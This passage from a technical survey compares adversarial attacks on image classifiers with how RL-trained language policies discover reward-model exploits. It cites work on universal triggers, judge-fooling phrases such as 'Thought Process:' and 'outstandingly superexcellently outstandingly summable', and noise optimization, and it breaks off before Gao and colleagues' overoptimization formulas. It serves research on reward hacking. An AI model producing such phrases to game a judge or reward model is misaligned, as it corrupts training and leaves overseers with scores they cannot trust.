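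With the same limit of 0.05 per pixel value, and any wrong label counting as success, the attack failed on 0.3% of photographs against Inception-v3 and on none against ResNet-50. The median number of queries was 24 for Inception-v3 and 11 for ResNet-50. For VGG-16 it was 1, because the opening stripes were usually enough to cause a wrong label.

Those classifiers had no special training against attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, allowing up to a million queries per digit. The score-only attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best gradient attack. On another hardened network, the score-only attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best gradient attack.

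More recent work has narrowed the gap further. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that a strong attack takes dozens of queries when the attacker sees scores and thousands when the attacker sees only labels. *BlackboxBench* (2023) compares 29 query attacks and finds that the best ones use gradients from a substitute classifier whose weights the attacker has.

The attack closest to policy training comes from Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. They train a new policy for every picture, with an average and a spread for each number in the change to the picture. A small critic network learns to predict the score of a change, and the policy follows the critic's gradient, with 120 policy updates for each query to the real classifier. On small photographs, the attack always succeeded and needed a median of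 50 queries, compared with 67 for the Square Attack on the same classifier. Reinforcement learning from scores alone is therefore a competitive way to find exploits, at least when each policy is trained for a single picture.

### Why dimension raises the cost, and structure lowers it

Random directions line up poorly with the gradient, as in the example of the linear flaw, so most of what each measurement adds to an NES estimate is noise. Averaging reduces the noise slowly. For n random directions in d dimensions, if the score is smooth, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

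√( n / (n + d) )

where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none. With 100 directions and Inception-v3's 268,203 numbers, the cosine is about 0.02. If the search uses a coarse pattern of 3,072 numbers instead, it is about 0.18. Keeping the same alignment requires n to grow in proportion to d.

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient. Any large improvement had to come from such knowledge, and they found two useful regularities. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, and the gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, with a cosine of about 0.9. An attack that used both regularities averaged 703 queries on the photographs where NES averaged 1,735. With a limit of 10,000 queries, its failure rate was 4.6%, compared with 22.2% for NES.

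The Square Attack also benefits from structure. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed scattered pixels with independent random signs, the attack on ResNet-50 took 401 queries on average. It took 73 when they changed the same number of pixels in solid squares. The number of queries depends less on the size of the input than on how many separate facts about the flaw the search has to find. If a scorer overrates one phrase, there may be only one fact to find, however long the replies are.

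### How much one episode reveals

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one complete attempt, such as a reply and its score. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that an episode of policy-gradient training (REINFORCE and its relatives) conveys only about one bit of information. The direction of each REINFORCE update depends only on the policy and the reply, so any new information about the scorer must come from the score minus the baseline. If that difference can take B distinct values, it carries at most log₂ B bits. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and a reward with 256 distinguishable levels carries at most eight, regardless of how many weights the policy has.

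A pass-or-fail result often gives much less information on average than its maximum of one bit. If half of all replies pass, each result gives one bit, but if one in a thousand passes, the average is about 0.011 bits. A policy that always gets the same reward learns nothing. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) presents the success of reinforcement learning on LLMs as a puzzle, because a single reward may cover hundreds of thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining gets a signal from every token.

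If a run conveys so little information, a policy should need very few adjustable weights to store it. Thinking Machines tested this by training a language model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, adjusting either all the weights or a low-rank correction with about 3 million weights. Both methods did equally well, which also suggests that the number of weights is not the dimension that makes score-only training inefficient.

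The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 replies each, or 320,000 scored episodes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million. NES needed a median of 11,550 scores to attack one photograph, so the smaller run used enough scores for about 28 such attacks, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run used enough for about 460. However, the smaller run had only 32 scores per prompt. That would be enough for the Square Attack on a fragile classifier but far too few for NES.

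The relevant number of scores depends on the flaw. If every prompt had its own unrelated exploit, the policy would have to find each one with 32 scores. If one exploit works on many prompts, every episode where it appears helps to reinforce it on all of them, so the relevant number is the total for the whole run.

Identifying a phrase that the policy writes once in a million replies takes about 20 bits, so the run's 320,000 bits would in principle be enough for 16,000 such phrases. A flaw spread over 10,000 coordinates, each with its own sign, takes 10,000 bits. The run could learn one such pattern if all prompts shared it, but learning a different one for each of 10,000 prompts would take 100 million bits. These are upper limits on what the run could learn about exploits, since in most episodes the policy learns something else.

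### Exploits that the policy never samples

A search can't learn from the score of an exploit it never tries. An image attack can try any pattern of pixels, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning tries only the replies it writes. Suppose the starting model writes a certain exploit once in a million replies. If that rate stayed constant, a run of 320,000 episodes would have a 27% chance of sampling the exploit at least once, and a run of 5.3 million would have a 99.5% chance. If the rate were one in a billion, the longer run would have only a 0.5% chance.

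Training usually has to sample an exploit many times before it becomes common. If each sighting doubles the exploit's probability, the first takes a million episodes on average, the second another half million, the third a quarter of a million, and so on, so the exploit becomes common after about two million episodes. A very high score doesn't necessarily speed this up. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular successor to PPO, subtracts the average score of a group of replies to the same prompt and divides by their standard deviation. In a group of 16, no reply's normalized score can exceed √15, or about 3.9, however much the scorer overrates it.

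Partial credit makes a rare exploit much easier to learn. Suppose an exploit consists of 20 unusual tokens, and the policy writes each one in one reply in a thousand, independently. All 20 would appear together once in 10⁶⁰ replies. But if each token raises the score a little by itself, training can learn them separately, at about 2,000 episodes each by the doubling rule. The policy that beat the Go program KataGo also learned in easier steps, because it first trained against weaker versions of the program.

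Graded scores matter in ordinary training too. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on programming problems. When the reward was the fraction of tests a program passed, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%. When the reward required passing every test, the share fell to 9.2%. A reward model also gives graded scores, so training against one finds both good answers and exploits more easily than training against a pass-or-fail check.

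### Does training add anything that the base model lacks?

In 2025, researchers disputed whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new or only makes them more reliable at producing what they already could. The evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Researchers sample k answers from the model for each problem and count it as solved if at least one is correct. The share of problems solved, called pass@k, measures reliability when k is 1 and comes closer to measuring what the model can produce at all when k is large.

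Yue and colleagues applied this test to mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. As Bagirov and colleagues summarize the results, the trained models did better at pass@1, but the base models overtook them at large k, and training often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Bagirov and his colleagues found the same reversal in their own model, though a small one:

| Problems | Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
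|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 1 | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| CodeContests | 128 | 54.1% | 51.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 1 | 21.1% | 26.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 128 | 51.0% | 49.3% |

Researchers at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it could solve some problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

The two results are compatible. If a base model fails 128 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as about 2%, and a long training run that returns to the problem many times could find and reinforce rare successes. Training can also build an ability in stages, if progress on easier problems makes correct answers to harder ones more likely. A short run with few samples per problem has less opportunity to do either.

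The narrowing also depends on the objective, as it did with the image generators that lost their variety. The objective is normally the average score of single answers, but Bagirov and his colleagues rewarded answers according to the best score in a group of k, and improved the average best-of-k score by up to 3.7 percentage points over other methods. An objective like this favors keeping rare, high-scoring answers, some of which will be exploits if the scorer is flawed.

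The narrowing is partly reassuring about exploits, because as training concentrates on replies that already score well, it can make an exploit that has not yet appeared even rarer. This kind of training can't reach the 20-token string from the earlier comparison of units, which has a starting probability of about one in 10⁹⁴, unless parts of the string raise the score. But a fluent reply that the scorer overrates, and that the base model writes once in 10,000 attempts, would appear about 32 times in the smaller run even if training never made it more common.

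Engineers can check for such replies before training by sampling repeatedly from the base model, but longer runs require more samples. If 8,192 replies contain no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700, and 320,000 episodes at that rate would include more than 100 exploits. To be 95% confident that the run would include fewer than one on average, they would need about 960,000 samples without an exploit. That estimate would apply only to the starting model, since each update changes which replies the policy is likely to try.

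## Exploits that work on every input

Because training uses each prompt only a few times, it favors exploits that work on many prompts, while an input search can use a different flaw for each input. How well an input search predicts the exploits training will find therefore depends partly on how many of the scorer's flaws are shared between inputs.

### One pattern for every photograph

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that searches for a single faint pattern v that changes a classifier's label for most of the photographs it is added to. The algorithm starts with v at zero and goes through a set of training photographs. Whenever a photograph x keeps its label after v is added, the algorithm computes the smallest further change that would give x + v a different label, and adds that change to v. If v then exceeds a size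 limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest pattern within the limit. It repeats these passes until v fools the classifier on a chosen share of the training photographs.

They used 10,000 photographs, about ten for each ImageNet class, and let each pixel value change by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. They then tested the patterns on 50,000 new photographs. Across six networks, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the new photographs, within two percentage points of the rates on the training photographs. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new ones. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) reports high fooling rates for patterns computed from only 100 photographs.

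The patterns also worked on networks other than the one they came from, with fooling rates between 39% and 74%. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes single patterns that work across datasets, tasks and versions of CLIP. A second network may have the same flaw, so it can be a poor check on a universal exploit.

### What universality costs the attacker

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also measured the straight-line length of changes. An average photograph has a length of about 50,000 on this measure. A change in a random direction would have to be about 20,000 long to fool the classifier on most photographs. By the √d rule of Fawzi and colleagues, the smallest change tailored to one photograph is therefore only about 50 long. A universal pattern of length 2,000 fooled the network CaffeNet on 85% of photographs, while random patterns of that length fooled it on 10%. The universal pattern was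 about 40 times as long as a tailored change and a tenth as long as a random change would have to be. The factor of 40 may be too high, since the algorithm doesn't look for the shortest pattern that works.

Tailored attacks should therefore succeed more often than universal ones of the same size. The Square Attack fooled two ordinary classifiers on nearly every photograph with only a slightly larger limit on the change to each pixel value (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04). *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) compared the two kinds of attack more directly by using generators to attack a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Changes tailored to each image did more damage than a universal pattern. But tailoring hardly matters against a network as fragile as VGG-16, which the Square Attack's random initial stripes usually fooled.

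Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offered a geometric explanation. The smallest change that fools a classifier on a photograph points toward the nearest decision boundary. If these directions were unrelated from one photograph to the next, a universal pattern would have to be about as long as a random one to fool the classifier as often. They collected the directions for many photographs and found that most lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the photographs. A random pattern of length 2,000 drawn from the 100 leading directions fooled the classifier on 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random pattern. Real classifiers therefore fall somewhere between a linear classifier, which is vulnerable along the same direction for every input, and one whose vulnerable directions are unrelated across inputs.

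A network can remain vulnerable to universal patterns even after training on them. The researchers trained the network VGG-F further on photographs altered with ten universal patterns, then computed a new pattern against the retrained network. The new pattern fooled the network on 76.2% of photographs, down from 93.7%, and further rounds of retraining brought no improvement. Stronger adversarial training works better. In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, universal patterns fooled adversarially trained networks on only about 10% to 25% of photographs.

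### Trigger words

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings of words that cause the same error when added to any text. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and computes the gradient of the loss L for each trigger token, averaged over a batch of texts. It then estimates how much the loss would change if a token with embedding e′ replaced the current one, e:

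change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

The estimate is rough, so the search runs the most promising candidates through the network and keeps the best.

Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the front of positive film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence did follow, adding "nobody" to it reduced one network's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03%. "Nobody" may change the sentence's meaning, but "championship" shouldn't, and adding it reduced accuracy to 0.8%. Both words worked equally well on a network that the search had not used.

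Researchers can sometimes find such words without gradients. Wallace and colleagues picked words by how strongly they were associated with contradiction in the training data. "Nobody" had the strongest association, and "no" reduced one network's accuracy to 2.3%. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that look natural to people, which a language policy is more likely to write than gibberish.

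### Phrases that raise a judge's marks

An exploit of a scorer used for training has to raise the score. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) searched for phrases that raise the scores a language model gives to summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. Using only scores, their search appended each word in an English word list to 40 summaries, kept the word that raised the average score most, and repeated this until it had four words.

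The judge, a model with 3 billion parameters, gave summaries of new articles an average score of 3.73. Adding two words raised the average to 4.44, and adding the full four-word phrase, "outstandingly superexcellently outstandingly summable", raised it to 4.74. The phrase also improved a summary's average rank among the 16 for its article from 8.5 to 1.03. Since each added word raised the score, a policy could in principle learn such a phrase in stages during training, if it ever produced the words.

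The same phrase raised Llama 2 7B's average mark from 3.74 to 4.44 but slightly lowered the marks from GPT-3.5 and Mistral. Phrases transferred better on a dialogue task. The best defense was to have the judge compare two summaries instead of grading one. A phrase found by attacking the comparison directly raised a summary's chance of winning from 50% to only 51.3%, and the most effective phrase for any quality tested raised it to 57.1%. Reward models like that of Stiennon and colleagues learn from comparisons but score each reply on its own, so they don't necessarily have this protection.

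Raina and colleagues also tried to detect the phrases by their perplexity. For summaries, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.70 and 0.74. This is only slightly better than flagging every text, which would have scored 0.67 because half the test texts contained a phrase.

### A policy that found its own phrase

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding a universal exploit by accident when a training run collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE on 30,000 questions, with four replies to each. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received the question, a reference answer and the reply, and answered YES (a reward of 1) or NO (a reward of 0). During the run, replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

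The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The remaining replies were similar openers with no solution after them. The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct, so training weights on scores alone had produced an exploit that contained no answer and worked on nearly every question. The run's KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, was too weak to prevent this. Turning a one-in-a-million reply into a certainty would have added a penalty of only about 0.14 points. The exploit was probably also easy to learn, since language models often begin solutions with such phrases and the policy only had to stop there.

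Zhao and colleagues tested ten replies with no content, including a blank space, a colon and "Solution" in four languages, on five sets of questions. The table shows the share each judge wrongly accepted, on average and for the worst combination of reply and question set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
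| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B, trained as a judge) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B (retrained) | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These were widely used models in mid-2025, and newer judges may do better. Whether a flaw matters for training also depends on how often the policy solves problems honestly. An opener that passes 90% of the time beats trying to solve hard problems, but one that passes 15% of the time helps only on problems the policy solves less than 15% of the time.

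Qwen judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer empty replies than those with 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare their own answer, instead of the reply, with the reference. In support of this, hiding the question from Qwen2.5-72B reduced its false acceptance rate on grade-school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. On more open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

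To make the retrained judges, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled those sentences wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The 7-billion-parameter version still agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. Multi-sub RM, trained on the ordinary examples alone, already accepted only 1.1% of the empty replies, so the added sentences account for a small part of the improvement over general-purpose models. The test used a fixed list of ten phrases, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched again after repairing VGG-F and still found a pattern that fooled it on most photographs. The equivalent test would be to train a new policy against the retrained judge, which Zhao and colleagues did not do.

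Universal shortcuts can be much milder than this. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the smallest trained policy began nearly every reply with "Unfortunately". Many of these replies were truthful, so the opening seems to have earned reward regardless of what followed it.

### How many samples a shared flaw takes

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained policies on mathematics problems with a judge as the only reward and no KL penalty. One check used a judge built to accept every answer written outside the box that normally marks a final answer. A policy began to exploit this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy produced only 5 unboxed answers in 76,800 samples and never learned the exploit. The earlier assumption that every sighting doubles an exploit's probability therefore overstates how quickly a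 policy learns it, at least in this setup.

A policy that had to learn an unrelated exploit for each of 10,000 prompts would need 3 million accepted samples, at about 300 per exploit. A run with 32 replies per prompt can't supply that many. The policy would also need the capacity to recognize each prompt and store its exploit. A network with billions of weights probably has that capacity, so the number of samples is the tighter limit.

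Many flaws that vary by prompt still follow a rule. Wallace and colleagues found that no trigger word did much to make networks classify a contradictory sentence as following from the first. They suspected that the networks are biased toward that label when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't create that overlap for every pair. A policy that reads the first sentence could copy its words into the second. The added text would differ for each pair, but the policy would have only one rule to learn. The image generators in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* similarly learned to tailor their changes to each image, though they were trained with the classifier's gradient.

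To show that a policy trained on scores alone had learned exploits that vary by prompt, researchers could start with replies that the scorer rates highly and the gold standard rejects. The scorer should overrate these replies more often than it overrates the starting model's bad replies to the same prompts. Otherwise, the policy has merely inherited the scorer's ordinary mistakes. Moving a reply to a different prompt should lower its score. The reply "Thought Process:" fails this test because the scorer accepts it on almost any question. Testing the policy on new prompts would show whether it had learned a rule for producing exploits or memorized them, since a rule should keep working. If the exploits are unrelated, the number of samples needed to learn them should grow roughly in proportion to the number of training prompts.

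## How a learned prior changes what the search finds

The reply "Thought Process:" is ordinary English, whereas input search often finds gibberish or static. A learned prior may explain the difference. It might protect policy training from exploits, or it might only change their form, so that training finds plausible but wrong outputs instead of noise. Experiments on pictures can isolate the prior's effect, because researchers can keep the scorer and its gradient fixed and change only how the search represents the picture.

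### One objective, several representations

A search can store a picture as pixel values, as a sum of waves or as the weights of a small network that draws it. If the picture changes smoothly with the stored numbers, the chain rule gives the slope of the score with respect to each number. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains why the choice of representation affects the result even when the objective stays the same. Some representations can produce only certain pictures, while others can produce every picture but make some high-scoring ones much easier to reach.

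Suppose a search stores a gray picture of 224 by 224 pixels as the sum of two layers. The fine layer has one value per pixel, and the coarse layer has 32 by 32 values that each cover a block of 7 by 7 pixels. If the score's slope is the same for all 49 pixels in a block, the slope for the block's coarse value is 49 times as large, so one gradient step moves each pixel 50 times as far as the fine layer alone would. If the slopes within the block cancel out, the coarse value doesn't change and each pixel moves only as far as the fine layer moves it. The search therefore builds up smooth patterns first, although the fine layer can still produce any static.

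The article also describes replacing the pixels with a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position. Adjusting the network's weights to activate part of a classifier produced smooth shapes that resemble paintings made with beams of light. Broad patterns appeared first and fine details later. The article shows the images but doesn't report their scores.

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, measured how much a network's structure favors natural pictures. They fed fixed random numbers into an image-generating network with several million randomly initialized weights, then adjusted the weights until the output matched a target picture. The network had not been trained on any photographs. It could eventually reproduce almost any picture, but it matched a photograph much faster than it matched static or a photograph with shuffled pixels.

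This preference matters when many pictures satisfy the objective equally well. In one task, the objective required only that an enlarged picture shrink back to the small original. On 14 photographs enlarged fourfold, adjusting pixels gave an average accuracy of 24.9 decibels (higher is better) and adjusting weights gave 27.0. Networks trained on many photographs reached 28.1 to 28.5. Ulyanov and colleagues also maximized classifiers' scores for classes such as "cheeseburger". With the classifier AlexNet, adjusting weights gave more recognizable pictures than adjusting pixels with a smoothness penalty, but the advantage was less clear with VGG-16.

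The preference for natural pictures weakens as the search continues. In *Exploring Properties of the Deep Image Prior*, Kattamis, Adel and Weller (2019) used adversarial examples as the targets. At first the network reproduced the photograph without the attack, and the classifier recognized the true class. Later the network reproduced the attack too, and the classifier's confidence in the true class fell again. On 500 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, five attacks reduced its accuracy to 5.8% on average. Fitting the network to the attacked pictures for 1,000 steps and classifying its output raised accuracy to 70.6%, though the same treatment reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs to 79.6%.

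### Searching many resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, built pictures from layers like those in the two-layer example, with sizes from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224. Their scorer was CLIP, which never learned to draw. It converts a picture and a text into lists of 512 numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The picture is

I = ½ + ½ · tanh( sum of all the layers, each enlarged to 224 by 224 )

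where tanh keeps every pixel within its legal range. The search adjusted all the layers together for 100 gradient steps. At each step it scored 32 copies of the picture, with random shifts and added noise, and averaged the gradients from three versions of CLIP.

Adjusting pixels directly produced the usual noise. Using the shifted, noisy copies and several versions of CLIP produced some structure but not a coherent picture. Adding the layers, which changed only the representation, produced a natural-looking picture. The layers needed the shifts and noise to work, and some versions of CLIP produced poor pictures for no obvious reason. The finest layer can express any picture, so the layers don't rule out the highest-scoring one. The experiment therefore shows what the search finds in 100 steps, and a longer search might find something else.

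The layers did not remove every exploit. The search tended to produce pictures with the requested content written as text. The words "volcanic eruption" are not noise, but they are a poor substitute for a requested photograph of an eruption. To discourage this, Fort and Whitaker subtracted a fraction of the score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition".

### Scorers whose gradients make sense to people

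A preference for natural changes can also come from the scorer. Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues used to harden classifiers, chooses the weights θ to minimize the average over labelled pictures (x, y) of

max over δ in the ball of loss(x + δ, y; θ)

Adversarial training teaches a classifier using the most damaging version of each picture that an attack can find. Changing a picture by gradient ascent on such a classifier's score for a class tends to add features that people associate with that class, such as a zebra's stripes. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) also reports it in classifiers smoothed with random noise, so adversarial training is not its only source.

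In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated images by ascent on a hardened classifier. They drew a random starting point for each image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the class, then used projected gradient descent to raise that class's probability. On ImageNet, the images had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. This score is high when a separate classifier gives confident and varied labels. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and should be low, was much worse, at 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4.

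Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too. The pictures had recognizable features of the right class, but part of their Inception Score was probably undeserved. Recognizable features can also be the wrong ones, as with one classifier hardened to distinguish horses from zebras. It apparently relied on backgrounds, so raising its zebra score did not properly turn a horse into a zebra.

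If aligned gradients guaranteed robustness, engineers could check a scorer by looking at what ascent produces. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have aligned gradients without showing them any attacked pictures. To the usual loss they added

λ · sum over classes k of [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓf_k(x), g_k(x) ) ]

where f_k is the classifier's score for class k and g_k(x) is a direction that should make x look more like that class. One simple choice for g_k points from x to the most similar training picture of class k. The resulting classifiers resisted attacks much better than ordinary ones and about as well as adversarially trained ones.

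Other classifiers have aligned gradients but little robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports this combination in classifiers adversarially trained against very small changes. *MAGIC* (2022) uses it deliberately, training a classifier against changes with a straight-line length of only 0.05 to get useful gradients without losing accuracy. Aligned gradients thus make some robustness more likely but don't guarantee it. People also judge the alignment only by looking at pictures, so a scorer whose gradients look aligned still needs to be tested with a strong attack.

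### Pictures that change what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether attacks on adversarially trained classifiers also affect people. They used four versions of the classifier ResNet50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained against changes of length 1, 3 or 10. Each version guided a gradient search that altered photographs, either to remove the correct label or to produce a chosen label from the other eight. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and picked one of nine animal categories.

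The largest changes had a length of 30, or about 0.08 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, and random changes of length 30 have no effect on people's answers. Changes guided by the ordinary classifier had almost no effect either. When the classifier hardened at length 3 guided the changes, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the search aimed at a chosen category, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the chosen category, within the same limit on length, had no such effect.

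The search method and the size limit were the same for all four classifiers, so how a classifier was trained determined whether the changes meant anything to people. But people typically needed changes about twice as large as a second hardened classifier did to make errors at a similar rate, so a range of changes fool that classifier but not most people.

Whether the larger changes are exploits depends on the standard. A picture that most people call a cat largely deserves its cat score if the standard is what a person sees at a glance, but if the standard is what the original photograph showed, the search has misled the people checking the pictures too. When the search started from random noise, people picked the target category 70% of the time, more often than when it started from photographs, although the pictures for some categories looked unconvincing. With only nine answers to choose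 from, a person can pick "frog" without thinking that the picture is a good one.

### Searching the noise of a frozen generator

An image generator trained on photographs supplies a much stronger prior than layers or random weights. Noise optimization keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts the random numbers z from which it makes a picture:

z_new = z + α · ∇_z r( G(z, c), c )

Here G(z, c) is the picture for prompt c, r is the reward and α is the step size. This is still input search because it works on one picture at a time, but every candidate passes through a model of realistic pictures.

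*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method with direct noise optimization (DNO), a 2024 method that penalizes statistically unusual noise. When the prompt asked for a fly and the reward came from an aesthetic predictor, DNO produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. When the prompt mentioned a white cat and the reward was darkness, it produced an almost black picture without the cat. Across 45 animal prompts, DNO raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 9.04, while the best of 50 ordinary samples averaged 6.11.

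Limiting the noise does not necessarily limit the picture. Zhai and colleagues prove this with a one-number model of denoising, in which each step multiplies the current value by θ and adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ. If θ is greater than 1, then after many steps the KL divergence between the results of two starting values is about

KL ≈ (θ² − 1) / (2σ²) · (z₁ − z₂)²

Starting values 0.1 apart give distributions 50 nats apart when θ is 10 and σ is 0.1, but only 0.001 nats apart when θ is 1.1 and σ is 1. The proof therefore shows that a small change in noise can have a large effect, but the size of the effect depends on the generator. The compared methods choose the noise for every step, not only the first. If the later noise stays fixed in the one-number model, a difference in the starting value grows by a factor of θ at each step. Even with θ at 1.1, 100 steps multiply it by nearly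 14,000.

Noise can also have a typical length and still be extremely unusual in the direction that affects the reward. Suppose z contains 10,000 independent numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward depends on a single direction. Moving z by 10 in this direction increases its typical length from 100 to only 100.5, but random noise would get that far about once in 10²³ draws. A gradient search can therefore find pictures that best-of-N never would, and a check on the noise's length would detect almost nothing.

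MIRA instead penalizes a change in the distribution of pictures. The KL divergence between the pictures from the original noise z₀ and those from the optimized noise z is too hard to compute, so Zhai and colleagues minimize an approximation:

loss = −r(x₀, c) + β · (S₀ − S)

At each denoising step, the diffusion model estimates a vector that points toward more probable pictures. S is the sum of the squared lengths of these vectors for the optimized noise, with each step weighted by its noise level. S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. The penalty, S₀ − S, can be negative, unlike a true KL divergence, so a search could in principle exploit it.

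In a comparison, 100 volunteers preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's 80.3% of the time, with ties counted as half. The preference shrank to 55.8% on a larger image model with a different reward. GPT-4o preferred DNO's pictures to the unmodified generator's for 19 of 45 prompts, so a much higher aesthetic score brought no clear improvement. GPT-4o was instructed to avoid oversaturated and unnatural pictures, which favors MIRA's style, but the volunteers had no such instruction.

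Part of MIRA's advantage comes from searching less far. Its average aesthetic score was 5.65, which is below best-of-50's score and represents only 8% of DNO's gain. Stopping DNO early might have given similar pictures, and Zhai and colleagues do not compare the two methods at equal scores. The darkness and brightness results are stronger evidence that the penalty helps, because MIRA kept about 85% of DNO's gain and its example pictures still showed what the prompts asked for.

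### What a prior excludes and what it only delays

The experiments support the view that a learned prior protects against exploits that look like noise, but whether the protection lasts depends on the type of prior. A network too small to produce static rules it out for the whole search. A deep image prior or a set of layers can still produce static and only makes other images easier to reach, so its protection weakens as the search continues. A penalty on improbable outputs applies throughout the search, but a large enough gain in score can outweigh it.

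A language policy gives every token some probability, so pretraining delays gibberish without ruling it out, much as a deep image prior fits photographs sooner than noise. A KL penalty discourages gibberish throughout training, and training on scores alone delays it further, because the policy has to sample gibberish before it can be rewarded for it. A short run, or one with a strong enough KL penalty, should therefore produce little gibberish even if the reward model badly overrates it.

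The other reading fits the remaining failures better. One picture had words in place of a volcano and another was attractive but lacked the requested fly, yet neither contained static. Fine-tuning an image model's weights on similar rewards also produced recognizable pictures with exaggerated detail or the wrong texture. A model of realistic pictures can't prevent such failures by itself, because a realistic picture may still not match the request, and the aesthetic predictor doesn't take the request into account.

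An unrestricted search that finds static or gibberish shows that the scorer has flaws, but gives little evidence about which ones a policy will exploit. A search restricted to fluent replies, or to pictures from a frozen generator, finds inputs closer to what the policy will produce, at least early in training.

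## Ordinary policy training against a reward model

In ordinary training, a language policy receives only scores, must handle many prompts with one set of weights, and starts from a strong prior. These conditions make noise-like exploits unlikely. Gao and colleagues measured how much harm such training still does, and much of the later work on overoptimization builds on their experiment.

### Gold reward rises, then falls

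Gao and colleagues took their gold model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project to make language models follow instructions. In each pair of replies, the one with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred, so the labels contained no random noise. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 labelled pairs and kept another 10,000 for testing. They optimized the replies of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N and PPO, with no KL penalty except in one set of runs. They shifted all scores so the starting policy averaged zero, and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

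Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold reward R:

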